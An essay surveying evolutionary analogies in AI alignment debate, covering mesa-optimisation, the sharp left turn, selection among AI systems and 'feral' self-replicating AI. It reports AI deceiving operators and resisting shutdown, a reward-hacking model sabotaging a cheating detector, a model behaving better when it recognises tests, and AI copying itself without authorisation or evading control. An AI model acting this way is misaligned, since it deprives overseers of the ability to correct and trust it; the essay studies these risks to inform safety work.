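*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. Developers choose a score, such as the share of questions a neural network answers correctly, and let a learning algorithm adjust the network's weights to improve it. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it, and repeats this many times.

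Some of the resulting networks may be optimisers, meaning they search through possible plans or outputs for those that do best by some internal criterion. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Most organisms aren't optimisers by this definition either. A plant follows rules that selection has favoured, whereas a human can think up a plan that no ancestor tried.

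If training produces a network that plans, the learning algorithm and the network are both optimisers. The learning algorithm is the "base optimiser", and developers specify its objective. The network is a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word for "below", and it has whatever objective happened to earn good scores in training rather than one that somebody specified directly.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. Its developers reward it for reaching a door, and in training every door is red and nothing else is. Two goals then fit the rewards equally well:

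- O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

Both goals earn the same rewards in every training maze, so the rewards cannot favour one over the other. The developers might then put the agent in a maze with a blue door and some red objects. An agent that learned to seek the door will go to it, while one that learned to seek red things will go just as skilfully to a red object. The agent that goes to the red object has carried its abilities over to the new maze, but not the intended goal.

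Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned. They use "inner alignment" for a match between the network's objective and the training score, and "outer alignment" for a match between the score and what the programmers intend. They also describe a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a network models the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Adding blue doors to the training mazes might not expose such a network, because it would do well there too.

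None of this implies that training usually produces mesa-optimisers, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions for it are very poorly understood. In a footnote, they call the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The maze example supports the same logical point without relying on biology.

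### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that some AI system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far beyond anything in its training. Humans similarly went to the moon, although natural selection never favoured skill at building rockets. Soares predicts that the system's good behaviour will fail to carry over at the same moment, which he calls the "sharp left turn".

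His evidence is again human evolution. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, since they cannot reason about genetic fitness. Humans can, but gaining that ability did not make them eat for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

Soares argues that very different tasks teach the same general ability to think accurately, because a false belief leads to failed predictions in any field. Nothing comparable corrects a system's aims, since a system with a perfectly accurate picture of the world could still want almost anything. He adds that a system that reasons well can work out that it will achieve most aims more easily if nobody switches it off. This gives it a reason to overcome any habit of accepting shutdown that its developers have trained into it.

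He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI systems in video games. The systems learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the systems' habits of accurate thinking still work, but the systems start to avoid shutdown and to deceive their operators when that is useful.

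The story shows why Soares is not reassured when chatbots do well on ethics tests. It also makes his view hard to test, since he expects most of the reassuring evidence to appear whether or not he is right. He concedes this, and says people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, brought the argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". MIRI's *The Problem*, from the same year, gives a shorter version. Sweet and fatty flavours were a reliable sign of nourishing food until people invented junk food. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that the analogy holds because both find simple solutions that barely work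 and then build on them.

Contrary to Soares, other researchers hold that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes summarises their case in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* (2025). People can usually say what they want long before they know how to bring it about. Byrnes, for instance, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to actions far beyond human ability and check with people whenever it was unsure.

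Byrnes thinks that much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how AI will work. If people approve nearly every step, they can clarify their wishes whenever a new option appears. If AI systems make discoveries on their own for long periods, they will face options that nobody considered in training, and may stop behaving well. On this view, how far aims generalise depends partly on how much people continue to supervise AI, which the evolutionary analogy leaves out because nobody supervised humans.

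### Eight billion humans

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell disputes that humans are a failure by evolution's measure, since they outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. He says Soares criticises a detail of human design while ignoring humans' reproductive success. Evolution did not need to make people think about genetic fitness, because hunger, lust and love of children led them to survive and reproduce. Cannell adds that if clever species regularly lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out, but we find none.

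Commenters under his post replied that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. Suppose that carriers of a gene always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene also harms everyone as it spreads, so that each individual's offspring are multiplied by

1 − 0.2*p*,

where *p* is the share of the population that carries the gene. The carriers' advantage never changes, so the gene keeps spreading. If each non-carrier originally left one surviving offspring, then once everyone carries the gene each individual leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84, and the population shrinks by 16% per generation. Selection has produced this result although it is bad for the species. By the relative measure, people who could easily have more children and choose not to are doing poorly.

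Cannell answered that the choice of measure hardly matters. The feared outcome with AI is human extinction, which would be a score of zero, and humans have not scored zero by any reasonable measure of evolutionary success. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses evolution to argue that a mismatch always ends in total failure. But it does not show that evolution gave people the right goal, since a system can get good results for a long time while pursuing a different one.

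In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human beings escaped evolution's aim. Sperm banks pay donors, although a man who wanted to spread his genes should be willing to pay the sperm bank. Few tyrants have used their power to father thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that would replace the DNA in a child's cells with something else but leave the child healthy, long-lived and otherwise the same. They expect that many parents would be delighted, and conclude that these parents care about their children and not their DNA. An AI that cared about kindness in the way people care about genetic fitness might eventually find a substitute for kindness that people would think worthless.

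The thought experiment is persuasive about what parents value, though it depends on a technology that nobody has. Selection may also respond to contraception, because people with a stronger desire for children will tend to have more descendants. But that could take many generations, and human technology changes much faster.

A more basic problem is that nobody can settle whether humans have failed, because evolution never intended large populations, common genes or DNA. As Kaj Sotala notes in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), biology textbooks warn against thinking of evolution as an agent that does anything at all. Developers do have intentions, so if they meant a model to write working code and it learned to cheat on the tests instead, the mismatch is a matter of fact.

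### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope (2023) makes a different objection to the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

In most species, each animal learns a great deal during its life and loses nearly all of it at death. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those slowly. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts twenty years, each individual makes about 1.2 billion updates for every generation of genetic change. Humans reduce this loss by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

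On his account, human abilities shot up because an immense amount of learning that had been going to waste suddenly began to accumulate. AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They use most of their computing power to train one large network, whose weights keep what it learns, rather than running millions of small learners, deleting them all, and then slightly adjusting the design. New models often start from scratch, but each generation uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier training would add comparatively little.

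Pope also denies that condom use is an example of a goal that generalised wrongly. The red-door agent is a single trained system in a new environment, whereas each human brain learns from birth in its own surroundings. An ancient human and a modern one are therefore two separate training runs with different data. It is unsurprising that they behave differently, and he thinks we can't learn anything from this about how one trained AI would behave in a new situation.

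He does not rule out very rapid progress, since AI systems might contribute to AI research or gather data that improves their own abilities. But he expects developers to be able to study both processes in existing systems. He also expects most alignment techniques to survive improvements in capability, since methods developed for one kind of model have usually worked on the next with some ordinary engineering.

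In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that AI systems that improve AI research or produce better training data would be doing much the same thing humans did when they began to teach one another. If many fast copies of a system could each do the work of a human researcher, they might speed up progress enormously, even without the kind of wasted reserve Pope describes. He is also not reassured by the point about separate training runs, because if a mind's aims depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details, its aims may keep changing too.

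Byrnes objects that passing on ideas is only part of how culture works. People also judge which ideas make sense, discard the bad ones, and build on the rest. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data. He thinks AI systems able to do this in every field would keep creating new situations for themselves, as humans have. Pope's account of human history is also uncertain. Other animals learn by imitating their parents, and nobody has established exactly why culture began to accumulate in our ancestors and not in theirs.

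Pope has the stronger argument about speed, because anyone who uses human history to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities needs to identify a mechanism that also exists in AI development. AI-assisted research is one candidate. His reply is less effective at ruling out a mismatch. Even if each brain learns afresh, selection had to work through drives such as hunger, and those drives led people to things that no longer helped them reproduce.

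### Childhood and dog breeding

Pope and Byrnes think learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. A brain continually adjusts its connections in response to errors and rewards, much as training adjusts a network's weights. In this comparison, the genome corresponds to the program that developers write to set up training, and an adult corresponds to the trained model.

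Byrnes shows what this changes with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them brains that learn, along with drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She checks that they do well in Africa, then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, open-world video games, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Unlike evolution, Ev planned and tested her design, and the results still surprised her. But she was away for 100,000 years, and AI developers can watch their systems more closely.

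*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI training to dog breeding instead of human evolution. Breeders choose both dogs' surroundings and the behaviour they breed for, as developers choose training data and rewards. Most modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Training also has two advantages over breeding. It adjusts every weight after each batch of examples, without having to wait for a useful mutation, and it produces models that can represent ideas such as "what a good companion would do", which no dog's genome contains.

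The essay acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A superintelligent dog might replace its owner with one who would throw the ball forever. Similarly, a model may understand what its developers want without being motivated by it. For example, some chatbots can recognise a user's delusion but go along with it because training has also rewarded them for being pleasant to talk to.

The three processes differ in several ways that bear on the argument:

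| | Human evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Training an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which influence how brains develop and what they find rewarding | Connections in one brain | The network's weights |
| Feedback from one step | Which individuals left more descendants | Errors, pleasure and pain, from moment to moment | A helpful direction of change for every weight |
| Who chooses what to reward | Nobody | Mostly nobody; inherited drives, with some influence from parents and culture | Developers |
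| Who can inspect and correct the result | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner, mainly by observing behaviour | Developers, by testing, retraining and partly by examining the weights |

The second row involves a very large difference in information. A breeder who keeps half of the puppies makes a single yes-or-no judgment on each whole animal. In a network with ten billion weights, each step of gradient descent provides ten billion numbers, one per weight, although much of their information overlaps. Training can therefore fit a network to a score much more closely than selection can fit an animal to its environment.

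A closer fit does not solve the problem of the red doors, however, because both goals earn exactly the same score. Developers can help by noticing the ambiguity and adding a blue door, which nothing in evolution could do. But they may miss ambiguities in tasks more complicated than a maze, and they cannot yet compensate by reliably reading a network's goals from its weights. MIRI quotes Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, as saying in 2024 that it was ridiculous to treat progress in the field as being "on top of this". Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence about a system that keeps learning. He thinks close supervision while the system runs could help more.

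Human evolution is good evidence that a mismatch is possible, because selection for genetic fitness produced minds that want other things. It can't show how likely a mismatch is in AI, because it is a single case, and evolution and AI training differ in who chooses the rewards and whether anyone can correct the result. Mowshowitz is right that it is still some evidence. It would have been reassuring if people cared mainly about their genetic fitness, so we should be somewhat more worried because they don't. To estimate the risk more precisely, researchers have to train AI systems and see what they do.

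### What trained systems have done

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game, and rewarded them for collecting a coin that always lay at the far right end of the level. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the mistake became much rarer. CoinRun is an implemented version of the red-door maze, and here the problem was easy to fix once someone had noticed it. The experiment does not show whether the agents planned towards a goal or had only learned a habit of running right.

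Training a language model on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, and some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. A version published in Nature in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50% in some models. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a class on security, which shows that the same code can teach a model different things depending on the apparent reason for writing it. Developers would not normally train a model on such data, so the result does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

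In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, which training rewarded, but it also began to behave badly in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks that required it to act on its own. A simpler remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, worked better. The model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

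Training can also move behaviour a long way in the intended direction. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written rule against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. Covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% across varied tests. The trained model's output also stated more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments indicated that the model took covert action less often when it treated the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, and the model may follow the rule less often when nothing suggests it is being tested.

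## The argument that competition will select for selfish AI

A model can acquire an unintended goal during training. A separate worry is what happens after training, when many systems compete for customers and computing power, and people copy some of them far more than others.

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that machines have no reason to seek power, because they lack the history that gave animals that drive. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise the reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?*, natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so the animals it produces tend to be selfish and to seek dominance. Digital systems do not come from natural selection, so on this view anyone who expects the same of them is mistaking them for animals.

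This answer is incomplete, because a system might protect itself without having evolved to do so. As Soares argues, it can achieve most aims more easily if nobody switches it off. Machines might also evolve, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that they will.

### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build systems that care about people, but he expects less scrupulous developers to outcompete them.

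He argues that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, so he expects many specialised agents rather than a single all-powerful machine. They will also keep traits from one generation to the next. He defines this broadly, so a developer who imitates a rival's system or reuses its training data also passes traits on. Finally, some systems will spread further than others.

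Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but people found it slow and insecure and switched to Google's Chrome. Microsoft's current browser is built on the same technology as Chrome. This is a fair example of selection among products, but it gives no reason to fear selection, since Chrome spread because it did what users wanted.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken people's ability to keep only the AI systems that serve them well. A company might at first check every advertisement its AI writes, stop checking after a year without mistakes, and later just ask for a new campaign based on past successes. It may go on to give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire staff. A company that refused would fall behind its rivals. Competition also weakens the rules that owners impose. An agent told "don't get caught breaking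 the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general.

He thinks that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, was stronger and more versatile but much harder to explain. Language models then showed abilities that their developers had not anticipated. These examples are good evidence that developers will give up understanding for performance, but not that any of these systems became more selfish.

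Hendrycks uses an analogy with animals to argue that competition will select for selfish AI. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs alike would not last, because the killers would leave more offspring. An AI system might spread by being useful. But even without intending to, it might also spread by telling its owner what the owner wants to hear, become so entangled in a company's daily work that nobody dares to switch it off, or gather money and influence that help it with whatever task it has.

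Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" very broadly. He writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a dishwashing machine is selfish when it replaces a kitchen porter. If every trait that helps a system spread while making someone worse off counts as selfish, selection favours selfishness almost by definition, and we can't infer from the word whether a system would harm people in ways that matter. To make his argument work, Hendrycks has to show more specifically that systems that deceive people, resist shutdown or gather power will be copied more than systems that don't.

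### Why cooperation might not include people

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that share blood with hungry companions and worker ants that never breed. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect people from AI.

One explanation is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry it too. The usual condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

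*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* measures how closely they are related. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so a sacrifice that costs the helper one offspring pays if it gives a sibling more than two. Hendrycks misstates the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. People and AI systems have no recent ancestor in common, so *r* is effectively zero and no benefit to people would be large enough. Two identical copies of one model, in a population that also contained other models, would have an *r* of 1. Selection would favour helping between them whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over people.

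Reciprocity can sustain cooperation between strangers. If someone gives up *c* now to do a favour and receives a return worth *b* with probability *w*, they gain on average when *w* × *b* > *c*. People can return favours to AI systems as long as the systems need them to build chips and run power stations. Hendrycks expects this to change once AI systems far surpass people, and he remarks that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. A good reputation would also lose its value, since it is useful only among those who can return a favour.

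Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of cheats, as Darwin suggested of tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves. But competition between groups protects people only if including them makes a group more effective, and Hendrycks expects groups of only AI systems to eventually do better than groups that include people. He adds that chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and attack outsiders without mercy.

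He also does not rely on intelligent systems to reason their way to kindness. That would require that moral truths can be discovered by reasoning, that those truths are good for people, and that a system that discovered them would act on them.

Hendrycks proposes remedies meant to change what selection rewards. Developers can set better objectives in training, though these are easy to get wrong. His example is a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and later began pushing children in. Developers can also inspect a system's plans and build in something like a conscience. Regulators could restrain reckless companies, and cooperative AI systems could band together against those that exploit others. None of these measures is reliable alone, so Hendrycks recommends combining them, as health authorities do with masks and vaccines. He also allows that unprecedented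 global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

### Domesticated and feral

Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on cases like the sheepdog. It works for a farmer who is neither its kin nor a member of its species, mainly because farmers bred from the dogs that obeyed. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. But people have often killed dogs that attacked them, or stopped those dogs from breeding, so selection has favoured meekness in many breeds.

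Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" during his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions, which also cover breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. He then draws a conclusion that is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants spread.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks himself invokes, shows why this matters. If offspring resemble their parents exactly,

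change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies that a system leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer.

Suppose that half of a population of AI agents cut corners (*z* = 1) and half follow the rules (*z* = 0). If each corner-cutter leaves 1.2 copies and each rule-follower leaves 1.0, the covariance is 0.05 and the corner-cutters' share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation. If customers abandon some of the corner-cutters, and they leave 0.8 copies on average, the covariance is −0.05 and their share falls to about 44.4%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they do not determine whether corner-cutting spreads, which depends on what customers, developers and regulators reward.

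The full equation has a second term for differences between parents and offspring, which includes the effects of redesign. In the first case, developers could cancel the rise by retraining one corner-cutter in twelve each generation.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness and a hunger for dominance are unlikely to give AI systems an advantage while people reward other things, such as customer satisfaction and compliance with regulations. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army that selects AI for lethality will get lethal AI, just as some people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations, selection would probably produce systems that resisted being switched off. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed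 on their own.

AI systems that took charge of their own development could plan their successors, so they would not necessarily undergo blind selection either. Boudry and Friederich are right that such planning would make Hendrycks's mechanism less important, but it would not return control to people.

A more difficult objection is that a selfish system might understand how people choose and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that the system would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. But training can produce the first cases of selfishness. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. Selection can then spread such behaviour if people don't notice it.

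How much corner-cutting people need to catch depends on how well it is rewarded. Suppose that rule-keepers leave 1.0 copies on average, while corner-cutters leave 1.2 if they aren't caught and none if they are. If people catch a share *d* of the corner-cutters, those leave 1.2 × (1 − *d*) copies on average, which is less than 1.0 once *d* exceeds one in six. Moderate vigilance would be enough in this example to make corner-cutting less common, but it would also favour the corner-cutters that were hardest to catch.

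### Whether competition makes technology less safe

Hendrycks expects competition to keep lowering safety standards, but this has not happened in every industry. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, although early critics predicted that competing companies would skimp on safety.

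Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aeroplanes. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in many ways nobody has foreseen. Engineers also understand aeroplanes far better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing how genes work. This shows that people can direct selection without understanding what they are selecting, but not that they can do it safely. Boudry and Friederich mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

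Passengers who choose an unsafe airline risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to avoid it. But a company that uses AI to mislead its competitors or a regulator may profit while other people are harmed. Competition for customers makes a product safer when the customers are the likely victims and can recognise the danger. In other cases, regulators have to push companies to make it safer.

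Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure favours well-behaved AI. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to improve alignment, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. These scores are encouraging, but they may partly reflect models getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's o3 took covert action less often when it treated a situation as a test.

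### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less confident that people can keep AI domesticated. Their April 2026 paper in PNAS is about "evolvable AI", which they define as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their breeder scenario, in which people control reproduction, corresponds to domestication, and their ecosystem scenario corresponds to AI going feral.

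They think that breeding AI could fail in a way that breeding cattle has not. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, so farmers can select for milk yield without weakening their control over the herd's reproduction. But AI developers select for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that this could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. A system that is better at writing software, for example, may also be better at finding flaws in the software that confines it.

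Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that greater ability need not bring a desire to escape. But chess skill, like milk yield, is no help in escaping, whereas skill at programming, planning and persuasion is. The argument also does not require any desire to escape. Variants that get past human controls for any reason and then copy themselves will leave more copies than those that do not.

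Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. It has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests, but in a billion tasks it would fail about a thousand times. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, without knowing anything about genes. However, a dog with a rare fault can hurt only those near it, whereas a company may run the same faulty model for millions of people.

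### The lesson of pest resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base their main warning on an analogy with pests and bacteria. Spraying a field kills the vulnerable insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed, and antibiotics have the same effect on bacteria. An attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing would likewise favour systems that could evade it, unless it succeeded completely.

Suppose AI systems are spreading on their own, and each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of an evasive variant. The survivors then multiply until the population returns to its original size. Each round multiplies the odds of the evasive variant by 0.50 / 0.01 = 50. If the variant started at one in a million, it would make up about 86% of the population after four rounds. If each clean-up removed only 60% of ordinary copies and still 50% of the variant, the odds would grow by a factor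 of just 1.25 per round. Strict but imperfect control therefore selects for evasion much faster than lax control does.

This depends on some variants being evasive and on the survivors having time to multiply. A clean-up that removes every copy ends the process, as vaccination did with smallpox. But Boudry observes that such success is rare. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

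Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out, and he thinks somebody will probably release some eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have not overwhelmed their defenders, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Humans did wipe out many large, slow-breeding animals, but feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems working for people.

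Computer viruses provide only weak support for this. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. The history of viruses mainly shows how defenders have coped with human programmers, not with replicators that evolve. The comparison with parasites is also limited. A parasite that destroys all its hosts usually dies out with them, but this would protect people only as long as the AI systems needed them.

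Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas people have always controlled the reproduction of AI. They reply that they were comparing the warnings in the two cases. In their view, scientists already knew before 2020 how new animal diseases reach people, and stricter regulation could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all of them. Like the three researchers, he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

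### Humans and AI as one organism

Szathmáry warns that the result could be a new "major transition" in evolution, in which AI replaces people or at least dominates them. He and the biologist John Maynard Smith set out the idea of major transitions in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). These are rare changes in what evolves or in how living things pass on information. In several of them, units that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. Selection could then act on the whole chromosome, body or colony.

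If AI simply replaced people, the two would not have joined together in this way. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a closer parallel. They argue that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on them together, as a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists people's growing dependence on AI among the early signs.

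Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested how partnerships between humans and AI might be inherited. Children resemble their parents because they inherit their genes. If each child also received an AI device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices, the partnership between child and AI would resemble those of the parents. Partnerships that led to more children would then become more common. This would require only a custom of passing on the algorithms, with no change in human biology.

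According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, such human-AI partnerships would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. Current AI is far from meeting these conditions. People do not inherit their parents' chatbots, and a company can use one update to replace the assistant that millions of customers share, which removes much of the variation that selection would need. Human generations are also so long that the AI would change many times before selection had much effect on the partnership.

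The German technology site heise quotes Hochberg as saying that such a transition would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening". He accepts that major transitions often involve a loss of autonomy, but points out that they have also produced more stable forms of organisation, such as insect societies. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, illustrate both points. They descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus and can no longer live alone. People might likewise flourish in a similar partnership but be unable to leave it.

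### Who chooses today

People decide which commercial AI systems are copied. A model keeps running because somebody pays for its chips and electricity, and its developer decides whether to build a successor from it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures rather than on whole systems struggling to survive. Boudry concludes that a chatbot gains nothing by deceiving a user, because the deception doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be.

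This goes too far, because customers' reactions can affect whether a company keeps a model. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users complained. Some had become attached to its warm manner. The model did not plan this, but its behaviour helped to keep it running for longer than OpenAI had intended. Its fitness still depended on human choices, but these included users' choices as well as OpenAI's.

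Lewontin's conditions do not specify who does the copying, so companies satisfy them when they copy successful AI systems. But the selection that favoured infanticide in lions was blind, whereas developers choose with some foresight and can make large changes at once. Developers also borrow ideas from one another, which Boudry and Friederich think weakens selection because it mixes the lines of descent. But borrowing can also help a trait spread. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria acquire resistance genes from quite different lineages, and that an AI system might similarly find and incorporate code that helps it replicate.

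Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between planned breeding and natural selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Markets for AI may work similarly. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even if developers select for docility, online platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that the platforms and criminals are still human breeders, and that their different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish character.

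He is right that this is not blind selection, but people can still lose control of the result. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe, although no owner wanted that. Flattery could spread among chatbots in the same way, and no company could reverse it alone. Governments might be able to stop it by changing the rules for everyone. Without such coordination, AI could become very hard to redirect even though people made every decision about which systems to copy.

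### Signs that breeding is giving way to an ecosystem

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human intervention while continually improving their ability to do so. Müller and colleagues believe that AI has begun to meet the first condition. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security flaws. They say these abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible, but do not say that evolution produced them.

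Copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, recommend that regulators assess five properties of a system and its surroundings. Applied to the two scenarios, they suggest the following signs:

| Property | Breeder scenario | Sign of an ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A person or company starts each copy or approves the process that does | Systems obtain computing power and start copies that nobody authorised |
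| Inheritance | Developers decide what the next version keeps | Copies pass on altered memories, tools, code or weights without approval |
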